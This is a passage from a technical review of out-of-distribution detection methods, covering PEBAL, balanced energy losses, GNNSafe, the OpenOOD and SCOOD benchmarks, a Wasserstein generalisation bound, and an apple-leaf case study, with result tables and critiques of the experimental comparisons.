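Here p_y is the probability of the correct class and a is the price of abstaining. (The paper prints logits in place of probabilities, but logits can be negative, which would leave the logarithm undefined.) At a = 1, abstaining is as good as a correct answer, and at higher values it earns less credit. An earlier method, Deep Gambler, uses one fixed price for all inputs. PEBAL sets a separate price for each pixel:

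a = E(x)²

The energy in this formula depends only on the 19 ordinary classes. An ordinary pixel at its margin of −12 has a penalty of 144, and an outlier pixel at its margin of −6 has a penalty of 36, so abstaining counts four times as much on the outlier. If the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.02 and the extra class 0.90, the loss is 3.6 at an energy of −12 and 1.4 at an energy of −2, where the penalty is 4.

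Squaring the energy gives −6 and +6 the same value, so the formula works as intended only while energies stay below zero, but the outlier hinge sets no upper limit on them.

The loss also includes two small terms. One penalises differences in energy between neighbouring pixels, since they often belong to the same object. The other penalises the absolute value of the energy and is meant to keep anomalies rare. But when the energy is negative, this penalty raises it towards the anomalous side, which is probably harmless because the term's weight is only 0.000003.

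At test time, the anomaly score is the energy over the ordinary classes, slightly blurred across the image. The extra class affects training but is not included in the score.

### Results on road obstacles

Studies of road scenes usually report average precision (AP), a form of AUPR with anomalous pixels as the positives. FPR95 here is the share of ordinary pixels that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones. Anomalous pixels are rare, so a detector can have a low FPR95 but only a modest AP.

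The table shows how each part of PEBAL contributes to its results on the LostAndFound test set, which contains 1,203 photographs with small obstacles in front of a car. All figures are percentages.

| Training | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, energy score | 66.37 | 15.69 |
| Extra class, maximum entropy on outliers | 69.02 | 8.03 |
| Squared hinges alone | 70.24 | 8.92 |
| Abstention alone, fixed price | 72.73 | 3.81 |
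| Squared hinges and abstention | 77.19 | 1.19 |
| Full PEBAL | 78.29 | 0.81 |

The hinges alone did about as well as the extra class, with a slightly better AP and a slightly worse FPR95. Most of PEBAL's advantage comes from combining the hinges with the abstention term.

The choice of pasted objects mattered little. Tian and colleagues trained with a random 1% of the COCO classes, or one class, which was sometimes an object unlikely to appear on a road, such as a dining table. On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, a relabelled selection from LostAndFound, AP averaged 53.57% over six runs. It rose only to 57.86% with 75% of the classes. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a larger benefit from varied outliers on CIFAR-10, though with a different loss and measure.

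PEBAL was much weaker on Road Anomaly, a set of 60 internet images of animals, rocks and other obstacles of many sizes. PEBAL raised AP from 19.54% for the plain energy score to 45.10%, but its FPR95 was still 44.58%, which means it flagged almost half of the ordinary pixels, too many for it to be of much use in a car.

### Outliers that resemble the same few classes

Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that the labels a trained segmentation network gives to the pasted COCO objects are very unevenly distributed, with road among the most common. Their loss therefore regularizes outliers more strongly when they resemble the classes most often confused with outliers.

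The method first runs the trained classifier on the auxiliary outliers and counts the number Nᵢ that it assigns to each class i. The class prior of the outliers is

P(i) = Nᵢ / Σⱼ Nⱼ

An exponent γ then adjusts how uneven this prior is:

P_γ(i) = P(i)^γ / Σⱼ P(j)^γ

At γ = 0 all classes have the same prior, at γ = 1 the prior is unchanged, and values above 1 exaggerate the differences. Choi, Jeong and Choi use γ = 0.025 for ordinary CIFAR, 0.75 for CIFAR with rare classes and 3 for street scenes. If one class attracts 100 times as many outliers as another, these values change the ratio to 1.1, about 32 and a million, respectively.

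For each outlier x, the method averages the adjusted prior over the classifier's predictions:

Z(x) = Σᵢ p(i | x) · P_γ(i)

Z is high if the classifier takes x for a class that attracts many outliers. It enters the outlier penalty twice, as an addition to the margin and as a weight:

mean over auxiliary outliers of Z(x) · max(0, m_out + αZ(x) − E(x))²

The setting α controls the size of the added margin. The penalty on ID examples stays the same as in ordinary energy fine-tuning.

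The paper prints the hinge with its signs reversed, as max(0, E(x) − m_out − αZ(x)), which would penalise outliers for having high energy. It reverses the older fixed-margin loss in the same way. The form above subtracts the energy from the margin, as PEBAL and the pytorch-ood code do, and matches the paper's description, in which a higher Z increases the loss.

The next table compares two outliers for a ten-class network with m_out = −5 and α = 10. Both have an energy of −8 and a nearly certain prediction, but one resembles a class with 30% of the adjusted prior and the other a class with 2%.

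| | Common confusion | Rare confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Margin, m_out + αZ | −2.0 | −4.8 |
| Squared hinge | 36 | 10.2 |
| After multiplication by Z | 10.8 | 0.2 |

With a fixed margin, both penalties would be 9. The balanced loss makes the first about 50 times as large as the second, mainly because of the weight. Z also depends on the logits, so unless training treats Z as a constant, the network can reduce the penalty by moving an outlier's prediction to a rarer class instead of raising the outlier's energy.

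Even a uniform prior, which makes Z equal to 1/K for every outlier, changes the loss. Choi, Jeong and Choi set α to 10 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100, so αZ is 1 in both cases and the margin moves from −5 to −4. The weight cuts the outlier penalty to a tenth for CIFAR-10 and a hundredth for CIFAR-100. With γ = 0.025, the prior on ordinary CIFAR is close to uniform, so the balanced loss is almost a fixed-margin loss with different constants.

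### Gains on uneven data

Choi, Jeong and Choi tested the loss on street scenes, on ordinary CIFAR and on "long-tailed" CIFAR, in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The CIFAR results come from a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on 30,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, and are averaged over the six test sources of the semantically coherent benchmark. Choi, Jeong and Choi do not state which group the 95% in FPR95 refers to for CIFAR, so those figures are best compared only with each other. For street scenes, accuracy means the average overlap between predicted and true regions. All figures are percentages.

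| ID data | FPR95, fixed margin | FPR95, balanced | Accuracy, fixed margin | Accuracy, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, against Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 8.21 | 6.70 | 89.07 | 88.91 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | 33.79 | 30.60 | 74.53 | 76.22 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 64.54 | 61.15 | 40.65 | 41.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.82 | 14.51 | 93.30 | 93.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.02 | 42.93 | 74.95 | 74.83 |

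The loss helped where the data were uneven and made almost no difference on ordinary CIFAR. Such a small difference is odd if the weight cuts the outlier penalty for CIFAR-100 to about a hundredth. Either the code rescales the weight or fine-tuning is insensitive to it.

The clearest gain was in AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which rose from 45.61% to 54.58%. Adding the balanced hinges to PEBAL raised its AP on the same images from 58.81% to 67.07%. These figures may be optimistic because Choi, Jeong and Choi compared values of γ on these public validation images. On the hidden test images, which give stronger evidence, PEBAL's AP rose from 44.17% to 51.83%. On Road Anomaly, the balanced hinges lowered PEBAL's FPR95 but also lowered its AP from 45.10% to 43.58%.

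On long-tailed CIFAR-100, the balanced loss has a similar weakness with near-OOD images. It reduced FPR95 from 42.27% to 33.79% against SVHN, but against CIFAR-10 it raised FPR95 from 82.60% to 85.16% and lowered AUROC from 61.15% to 59.40%. Neither loss detects the CIFAR-10 outliers well, since random guessing gives an FPR95 of 95%.

The added margin and the weight each help alone, though in different proportions:

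| Outlier penalty | Lost and Found, AP | Long-tailed CIFAR-10, FPR95 | Long-tailed CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | 45.61 | 33.79 | 64.54 |
| Weight Z only | 47.10 | 31.00 | 61.92 |
| Added margin αZ only | 51.65 | 32.44 | 63.23 |
| Both | 54.58 | 30.60 | 61.15 |

On street scenes the added margin accounts for most of the gain in AP, while on long-tailed CIFAR the weight matters more.

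Some of the improvement may not come from balancing. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, FPR95 was already down to 32.80% at γ = 0.1, which reduces a ratio of 100 between two priors to 1.6. About a third of the full gain therefore appears when outliers are treated nearly equally. Choi, Jeong and Choi set α to zero for their fixed-margin baseline, so no comparison isolates the effect of raising m_out to −4 for all outliers.

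Reversing the prior gives better evidence for their explanation. With γ = −0.75, which pushes hardest on outliers that resemble rarely confused classes, FPR95 rose to 39.82% and accuracy fell to 64.24%. The best positive value, 0.75, was chosen using the same test averages as the main results, but all six positive values they tried gave a lower FPR95 than the fixed margin. Accuracy dropped below the baseline at 1.25.

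### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

The baselines for long-tailed data make the advantage of energy margins over OE less clear. Choi, Jeong and Choi fine-tuned an already trained classifier with each loss, and they also list results for networks trained from scratch with outliers. Those results appear to come from earlier work on long-tailed detection. The table gives average FPR95, with accuracy in brackets.

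| ID data | Training | OE | Squared hinges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 51.74 (69.79) | 33.79 (74.53) |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | From scratch | 34.65 (73.84) | 40.88 (74.68) |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuning | 76.73 (38.93) | 64.54 (40.65) |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | From scratch | 68.89 (39.04) | 71.78 (39.05) |

On both datasets, the squared hinges do far better than OE in fine-tuning, but OE does better when training starts from random weights. AUROC follows the same pattern. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, the hinges reach 91.92% in fine-tuning, compared with 85.04% for OE, but 89.31% from scratch, compared with 89.77% for OE.

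A comparison under one training procedure can therefore exaggerate the effect of the loss. With fine-tuning on long-tailed CIFAR-10, the hinge losses have an FPR95 18 points lower than OE's. When each method uses the procedure that suits it, the gap shrinks to less than one point (33.79% against 34.65%). On long-tailed CIFAR-100, it shrinks from 12 points to about four.

A likely reason for the reversal is that the energy penalties can outweigh the cross-entropy in a new network, while OE flattens logits that a finished classifier has already learned. A network trained with OE from the start can learn the classes and the uniform target together. The two sets of runs may also differ in training length and other settings, which affects comparisons between training procedures more than comparisons between losses within the same procedure.

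### Nodes in a graph

Energy margins can be used with any classifier that produces logits, because energy is computed from the logits. *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied them to graphs, where each example is a node linked to others, such as a research paper linked to the papers it cites or a user linked to followers. A graph neural network computes a node's logits from the node's own features and those of its neighbours.

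Their method, GNNSafe, also spreads the energies along the links. At each of two steps, a node's new energy is half its old energy plus half the average energy of its neighbours. A node at −4 whose neighbours average −10 moves to −7 in the first step. This assumes that linked nodes tend to come from the same source, so the neighbours' energies can correct an unusual one. Too many steps blur the differences between nodes and make detection worse.

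GNNSafe++, the version with outlier training, uses the energy fine-tuning loss but computes both squared hinges on the energies after this spreading. Wu, Chen and colleagues searched values of m_in from −9 to −5, m_out from −4 to −1 and λ from 0.01 to 1. Performance depended heavily on λ, and the best value differed between datasets.

One test used user networks from the streaming site Twitch. The German network supplied the ID data, the British network supplied the auxiliary outliers, and the Spanish, French and Russian networks supplied the test outliers. Another test used a citation network, with papers from before 2015 as ID data, those from 2015 and 2016 as auxiliary outliers, and those from 2018 to 2020 as test outliers. The table shows the effect of the hinges separately from the effect of spreading the energies. Figures are percentages, and FPR95 is calculated with ID nodes as the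 positive class.

| Squared hinges | Spreading | Twitch, AUROC | Twitch, FPR95 | Citations, AUROC | Citations, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 51.24 | 91.61 | 64.20 | 90.80 |
| No | Yes | 66.82 | 76.24 | 71.06 | 87.01 |
| Yes | No | 84.50 | 61.29 | 71.56 | 80.59 |
| Yes | Yes | 95.36 | 33.57 | 74.77 | 77.43 |

On Twitch, the plain energy score was no better than chance. The hinges improved detection far more than spreading did, and with both, AUROC reached 95.36% while classification accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. OE averaged 52.45% over the three test networks (the 55.72% in the paper's summary is for the Russian network alone). The test networks were absent from training, but like the auxiliary outliers, they differ from the ID data by language or country, which probably makes them easier to detect than an entirely different kind of shift.

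The gain on the citation network was much smaller, and the detector still accepted 77.43% of later papers. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) nonetheless called GNNSafe the state of the art for detecting OOD nodes.

Outlier training was often unnecessary on three other graphs, where Wu, Chen and colleagues made OOD nodes by rewiring the links, mixing the features or leaving out classes. On a network of products bought together on Amazon, the hinges raised the AUROC for detecting rewired nodes from 99.58% to 99.82%. On Cora, a small citation network, they raised it from 87.52% to 90.62%. For papers on topics left out of training, the closest of the three types of OOD node to the usual meaning of OOD, AUROC was 92.80% without the hinges and 92.75% with them.

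## Tests on outlier sources absent from training, 2021 to 2026

In the Twitch experiment, the test networks were new to the detector, but they differed from the ID data in the same way as the auxiliary outliers. Image tests may have a similar problem. Researchers usually call a test source unseen if none of its images appear among the auxiliary outliers, but outliers drawn from a large web collection may include many other pictures of the same subjects.

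Zhang and colleagues note that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. If a CIFAR-10 classifier is trained with outliers from that collection and then tested on CIFAR-100, the test images are new, but they come from the same source as the training outliers and probably show similar subjects.

A stricter test uses classes absent from the auxiliary outliers, and an even stricter one also takes its images from a different collection. Few tests of this kind include energy fine-tuning. Most compare only Outlier Exposure (OE) and related methods with detectors that use no outliers.

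### Sorting test images by content

Early benchmarks usually treated every image from another dataset as an outlier. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, that included the dogs in Tiny ImageNet, even though "dog" is a CIFAR-10 class. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the SCOOD benchmark, which counts such images as in-distribution (ID). It reclassified 1,207 of the 10,000 images in Tiny ImageNet's test set, 1,305 from Places365 and two from LSUN. SCOOD's training pool also mixes ID images with outliers.

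The new labels drastically changed the results of detectors that had seemed almost perfect. The table gives FPR95 in percent for CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet, with ID inputs as the positive class. MCD is an earlier method that trains two classifiers to disagree on auxiliary outliers.

| Detector | All of Tiny ImageNet as outliers | Sorted by content |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.46 | 55.0 |
| Energy score | 1.56 | 50.6 |
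| MCD | 0.01 | 68.6 |

ODIN and the energy score seem to have responded more to which dataset an image came from than to its subject. With the relabelled images, the ID test set has 11,207 images, and the threshold must accept 95% of them, or 10,647. A detector that accepts all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images must also accept 647 of the 1,207 relabelled ones, or 54%. If it scores Tiny ImageNet images without regard to their content, it will also accept about 54% of the real outliers. ODIN and the energy score come close to that figure.

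Yang and colleagues then compared methods on six test sets, using a ResNet-18 and the Tiny ImageNet training images as the unlabelled pool. Their method, UDG, groups similar images in every epoch. If more than 80% of a group consists of labelled images from one class, UDG adds the group's unlabelled images to that class. The remaining unlabelled images get OE's uniform target.

| Method | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
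|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outlier training | 50.03 | 83.83 | 81.66 | 79.31 |
| OE | 50.53 | 88.93 | 80.06 | 78.46 |
| MCD | 73.02 | 83.89 | 85.14 | 74.82 |
| UDG | 36.22 | 93.78 | 75.45 | 79.63 |

On CIFAR-10, OE was no better than the plain energy score at the FPR95 threshold, but it was much better at strict thresholds. When the detector could accept only one outlier in 1,000, OE accepted and correctly classified 20.25% of ID images, compared with 1.93% for the energy score. Yang and colleagues attribute MCD's poor results to overfitting, since it learned the training outliers well but did not generalise to other kinds.

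These results provide little evidence about energy fine-tuning because the comparison leaves it out. One of the six test sets, Tiny ImageNet, is a source seen in training.

### Near and far outliers in OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues chose the auxiliary outliers for OpenOOD v1.5 by class. For CIFAR, they started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes, which left 597. For ImageNet-200, which uses 200 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data, they used the other 800 classes.

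The near-OOD sets for each CIFAR dataset are the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet. The far-OOD sets are MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. ImageNet-200 has its own near and far sets, and the far ones include iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. The table compares OE with an ordinary classifier scored by its maximum softmax probability (MSP). The near and far columns give AUROC, and all figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

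| ID data | Near, MSP | Near, OE | Far, MSP | Far, OE | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 94.82 | 90.73 | 96.00 | 95.06 | 94.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 88.30 | 77.76 | 81.41 | 77.25 | 76.84 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 84.84 | 90.13 | 89.02 | 86.37 | 85.82 |

Outlier exposure improved near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100 by eight points and far-OOD detection by less than four, although near-OOD inputs should be harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the auxiliary outliers and Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD test set. The two sets have different classes, but both consist of ImageNet photographs.

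The AUROCs on the two near-OOD sets may therefore differ greatly. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that OE hardly changed a CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC against CIFAR-10. In the OpenOOD setting, the energy score without outlier training reaches about 79% on that pair. If the AUROC stayed at that level with OE, an average of 88.30% would require nearly 98% on Tiny ImageNet. The classifier may have learned to recognise shrunken ImageNet photographs, much as training on ImageNet-RC seems to have helped with other shrunken images.

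ImageNet-200 has no such shortcut during training, because the ID images and auxiliary outliers come from the same collection. OE raised near-OOD AUROC by only 1.5 points on this benchmark and lowered far-OOD AUROC by about one point. ASH, which simplifies a trained network's activations and uses no outliers, reached a far-OOD AUROC of 93.90%.

On CIFAR-100, G-ODIN, which changes the training but uses no outliers, reached 85.67% on the far-OOD sets, four points more than OE. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data helps mainly when the test outliers resemble those used in training. They base this conclusion on OE, MCD, UDG and MixOE, a variant of OE that blends ID images with outliers. The benchmark includes the energy score only as a post-hoc method, so it does not test energy fine-tuning.

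OpenOOD also has no outlier training for the full ImageNet with 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues found it difficult to collect outliers that do not overlap with the test sets, and knew of no relevant method that had succeeded at that scale. Hofmann and colleagues reported ImageNet results for Hopfield Boosting a year later. Gitpedia, a site that describes GitHub projects, still lists version 1.5, from June 2023, as OpenOOD's latest release. The developers plan to add text and multimodal models in version 2.0.

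*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with OE, using SVHN, CIFAR-10 or generated near-OOD images as outliers and Tiny ImageNet as an independent test set. The generated near-OOD images worked best. This result again concerns OE, but it fits the evidence that outliers close to the ID data are useful.

### A bound based on the distance between outliers

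A theoretical result gives one reason why detection should depend on this similarity. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's expected loss when the test outliers differ from the auxiliary ones. With high probability,

R_I(ŵ) + α · R_O(ŵ) ≤ min over w of [R_I(w) + α · R_A(w)] + α · L · W + O(1/√n) + O(1/√m)

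Here ŵ is the trained network, R_I is its average classification loss on ID data, and α is the weight of the outlier loss. R_O and R_A are the average outlier losses on unseen and auxiliary outliers, respectively. The last two terms are sampling errors, which shrink as the numbers of ID examples (n) and auxiliary outliers (m) grow.

W is the Wasserstein distance between the auxiliary and unseen outliers, which is the smallest possible average distance between partners when auxiliary outliers are matched with unseen ones. L limits how quickly the outlier loss can change, so the losses of two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most L · d.

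The middle term follows from these definitions. The losses of two matched outliers differ by at most L times the distance between them, so the average losses of the two groups differ by at most L · W. With α = 0.5, L = 0.2 and W = 3, the unseen outliers can add at most 0.3 to the limit. More auxiliary outliers from the same source reduce the sampling error but do not change the 0.3.

The bound shows when good training results guarantee good results elsewhere, but test outliers far from the training outliers can still be easy to detect. For example, training on web photographs helped an SVHN classifier detect emojis, which look nothing like the photographs. The bound also has no term for the distance between the test outliers and the ID data, which largely determines how hard near-OOD detection is. Nobody can measure W for outliers that have not yet appeared.

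Wang and colleagues use the bound to motivate a training method called DAL, which trains on the worst distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the auxiliary outliers. This reduces the middle term to α · L · max(W − ρ, 0). For example, if W is 3 and ρ is 1, the term is 2αL. However, a larger ρ makes the training problem harder, so the lowest achievable loss rises.

DAL alters the feature vectors of the auxiliary outliers by taking ten gradient steps that increase the OE loss, with a penalty on the size of the change. It then trains the classifier on the altered vectors.

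The proof does not apply directly to the squared hinges because they have no fixed L. For OE, the absolute values of the gradient's components with respect to the logits sum to at most 2. For the outlier hinge, they sum to 2(m_out − E(x)), which is 36 for an outlier at −23 when m_out = −5. Bounding the energies would give a finite L, but L would be large and the guarantee therefore weak. The theorem also assumes bounded losses, which holds for either method only if the logits are bounded.

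### Energy fine-tuning against OE on the same network

Wang and colleagues included energy fine-tuning in their experiments. They used one WideResNet design for all methods and took auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing those with the same labels as in-distribution (ID) data. They chose DAL's settings on validation data taken from the training sets, so the test outliers did not influence those settings. The table gives FPR95 on CIFAR-100 in percent, with ID inputs as the positive class.

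| Test outliers | OE | Energy fine-tuning | POEM | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 46.73 | 35.34 | 22.27 | 19.35 |
| LSUN | 16.30 | 16.27 | 13.66 | 16.05 |
| iSUN | 47.97 | 33.21 | 42.46 | 26.05 |
| Textures | 50.39 | 46.13 | 45.94 | 37.60 |
| Places365 | 54.30 | 50.45 | 49.50 | 49.35 |
| Average | 43.14 | 36.28 | 34.77 | 29.68 |

Energy fine-tuning did better than OE on average, as it had in 2020, and did about as well or better on every source. About three quarters of its advantage came from SVHN and iSUN. Its advantage on iSUN was only five points in the 2020 experiments, so the size of the gain on a given source is hard to predict. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 4.67% for OE, 3.46% for energy fine-tuning and 2.68% for DAL.

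A second comparison tests a CIFAR-10 classifier on harder outliers but omits energy fine-tuning. The most similar method it includes is POEM, which trains with the same squared hinges on outliers near the boundary. With CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, POEM's FPR95 was 35.11%, compared with 29.40% for OE, 25.45% for DAL and 50.47% for the energy score without outlier training. The hinges' advantage over OE on far-OOD sets may therefore not extend to near-OOD inputs. However, POEM and OE also train on different outliers, which could also explain the result.

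### The 2025 critique

Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a detector may fail on new kinds of outlier because its classifier never learned the features needed to recognise them. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an airplane. Its uncertainty shows whether it can choose between cat and dog, not whether the input is either one.

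One demonstration used a ResNet-18 trained only on the CIFAR-10 classes for airplanes, cats and trucks. The network's features for dogs, which were absent from training, overlapped almost completely with its features for cats. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Auxiliary outliers encourage a network to learn more features, but Li and colleagues argue that these features are often specific to the outliers used. They tested this on networks trained on ImageNet by keeping only the feature directions that best separated ImageNet from one set of outliers. With one such network, this improved detection of that set but worsened detection of two others. The experiment did not change the network itself, so it is only indirect evidence about outlier training.

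Their direct test of OE used CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and the 597 ImageNet classes from OpenOOD as outliers. They trained ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs, with and without OE, using three random seeds for each. The test outliers came from CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, SVHN, Textures, Places365 and MNIST. OE improved detection on most of these sets, though not on MNIST.

The same networks lost over 10% in accuracy under covariate shift. They classified familiar objects in STL-10 and CINIC-10, two other photograph collections with matching classes, and in CIFAR-10-C, whose images have 15 kinds of damage such as blur, fog and compression.

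Li and colleagues also report a significant drop in accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They adapted their code and settings from Zhang and colleagues, who found a drop of only 0.43 points.

Adding a class for outliers did not ensure that a network would recognise outliers of unseen kinds. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in a third class for outliers. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, since they resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. The test shows that similarity matters, but it used only two kinds of auxiliary outlier, so it does not show how a pool of hundreds of classes would perform.

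### Do the same costs apply to energy hinges?

The critique tests only OE, so its results do not necessarily apply to the squared hinge losses. Unlike OE, the outlier hinge does not require equal class probabilities. Experiments by Choi and colleagues suggest that the ID hinge also helps protect the logits of familiar images.

A detector may also reject altered images that the classifier labels correctly. Suppose a foggy picture of a truck resembles the auxiliary outliers, and its energy rises from −20 to −6. A detector with a threshold of −10 will reject it, even if the classifier still labels it a truck. Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this mistake. Classification may also get worse, because the hinge's gradient lowers the top logit most, which narrows its lead over the others.

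In the nearest experiment, by Bai and colleagues, energy fine-tuning lowered accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images even more than OE did. But the noisy images were in the training pool, and both methods treated them as outliers. The result shows how much the hinges can lower accuracy on altered images that enter the pool, but not what happens when the pool contains only other classes. A direct test would repeat the critique's experiment with the energy loss and measure both accuracy and the share of altered images rejected.

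The failure on MNIST does not seem to be common to all uses of squared hinges, and may depend more on the choice of outliers than on the choice of loss. When Wu, Ye and colleagues used squared hinges with altered copies of the CIFAR-100 training images as outliers, detection of MNIST improved. Some of those copies kept only the edges of objects, which may look more like handwritten strokes than ordinary photographs do.

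### Apple leaves and unseen flowers

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Devesh Shah tests energy fine-tuning on a practical task, using outlier sources absent from the auxiliary set. The classifier sorts photographs of apple leaves into five classes: healthy, scab, rust, powdery mildew and frog-eye leaf spot. Shah took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on 8,527 leaf photographs.

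The auxiliary outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, which contains images that ImageNet classifiers confidently misclassify as ImageNet classes. This is far fewer than the number used for CIFAR. The test outliers came from three other datasets, showing cars, textures and flowers. Shah treats the flowers as near-OOD because they look most like leaves.

Shah set the two margins from the energies of the leaf classifier before fine-tuning:

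- m_in is the median energy of the validation leaves.
- m_out is the median energy of 400 ImageNet-O images kept for validation.

With these margins, about half of the leaves and half of the outliers would be penalized at the start. Training in effect pushes the worse half of each group towards a level that the better half has already reached. If another classifier produced energies twice as large, both medians would double too, which avoids the mismatch that can arise when margins from one network are used on another. A few extreme images would hardly affect the medians.

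However, the rule does not guarantee that m_in is below m_out. Before fine-tuning, flowers tended to have lower energies than leaves, with an AUROC of 40.4%. If Shah had used similar flowers as auxiliary outliers, the two medians might well have been in the wrong order, and the loss would not have forced the groups to separate. Shah does not report the margins, but the results suggest that they were in the right order with ImageNet-O.

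The results in the table are percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the five classes. Shah does not say which group counts as positive in FPR95, so those figures are best compared only with each other.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Cars, FPR95 | Textures, FPR95 | Flowers, FPR95 | Flowers, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 93.4 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 | 41.5 |
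| Energy score, no outliers | 93.4 | 99.5 | 95.6 | 99.6 | 40.4 |
| Independent class outputs, no outliers | 94.2 | 90.4 | 66.0 | 74.5 | 79.4 |
| OE | 93.6 | 55.1 | 27.6 | 84.7 | 82.6 |
| WOODS | 91.6 | 85.8 | 59.7 | 84.7 | 76.2 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3 | 30.6 | 23.1 | 21.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra class for outliers | 94.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 99.9 |

Energy fine-tuning reduced FPR95 on flowers from 99.6% to 21.2%, while OE with the same outliers gave an FPR95 of 84.7%. Energy fine-tuning also lowered balanced accuracy by 1.1 points. In one example, the fine-tuned network gave a leaf an energy of −9.4 and a flower an energy of −1.4. Five logits of zero would give an energy of −1.6, so the network's output for the flower contained hardly any evidence for any class.

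The "independent class outputs" network replaces the softmax with five separate yes-or-no predictions. It used no outliers, yet its FPR95 on flowers was ten points lower than OE's, so part of the problem in this task comes from the softmax.

Fine-tuning also changed the network's features. Shah scored images by the distance between their features and those of the five most similar training leaves. This score reached an AUROC of 81% on flowers before fine-tuning and 98% afterwards. The original features already contained much of the information needed to detect flowers, but the logits did not reflect it.

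Shah reports an AUROC of 58% for the softmax baseline on flowers in the text, but 41.5% in the results table. The two figures add up to almost 100%, as they would if the score were reversed in one place. Shah also describes the energy score without fine-tuning as a meaningful improvement over the MSP, but the two have nearly the same results on all three test sets. Neither problem affects the comparison between energy fine-tuning and OE.

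In that comparison, Shah ran small searches for each method and reports the best configuration, without saying whether it was chosen on validation or test results. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs. Training was also sensitive to the learning rate. When it was too high, OE flattened the predictions for leaves, and energy fine-tuning failed to form a gap between the groups. WOODS needed an added cap on its penalty weights to prevent a 20% drop in validation accuracy.

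### The extra class that Shah excluded

Adding a sixth class, trained on the same 1,600 outliers, gave by far the best results. The resulting classifier detected cars and textures perfectly, with an FPR95 of 0.1% on flowers and the highest balanced accuracy. Shah treats it as an approximate upper bound and excludes it from the comparison because it was trained on labelled OOD data.

This reason is weak because OE and energy fine-tuning also need to know which training images are outliers. The extra class needs no other information about the outliers, such as what they show. All three methods are tested on the same unseen sources. If the extra class is unrealistic because clean outliers are hard to obtain, the other two methods are unrealistic for the same reason.

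The comparison is unfair because Shah trained the extra-class network from the ImageNet weights but started OE and energy fine-tuning from the finished leaf classifier, with a lower learning rate for at least OE. The extra-class network also used independent yes-or-no outputs, which had already improved detection without outliers. Its advantage could come from the starting weights, the outputs, the training schedule or the extra class itself. Separating these causes would require training with the energy loss from the ImageNet weights as well, or adding the extra class to the leaf classifier.

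Earlier results make it unlikely that the additional outlier class alone explains such a large difference. This method did worse than OE in the 2018 experiments, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that it performed about as well as energy fine-tuning on unseen sources. It can still work well in practice. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, a detector that learned artificial outliers as an additional class also recognised real unfamiliar objects.

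Pre-training on ImageNet may help to explain the near-perfect scores. The auxiliary outliers included no cars or flowers, but ImageNet has several classes of car and a few of flower, so the network had learned features for recognising both before it was trained on leaves. Further training on leaves alone may have weakened those features, which would favour the extra-class network because it started directly from the ImageNet weights.

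The leaf photographs also come from a single dataset with its own style, and none of the test outliers come from it. A network could tell the leaves from the outliers partly by background, lighting or framing, as detectors seem to have done with CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Shah names other crops among the inputs an orchard tool would encounter, but the tests include no leaves from other crops and no apple leaves with an unfamiliar disease.
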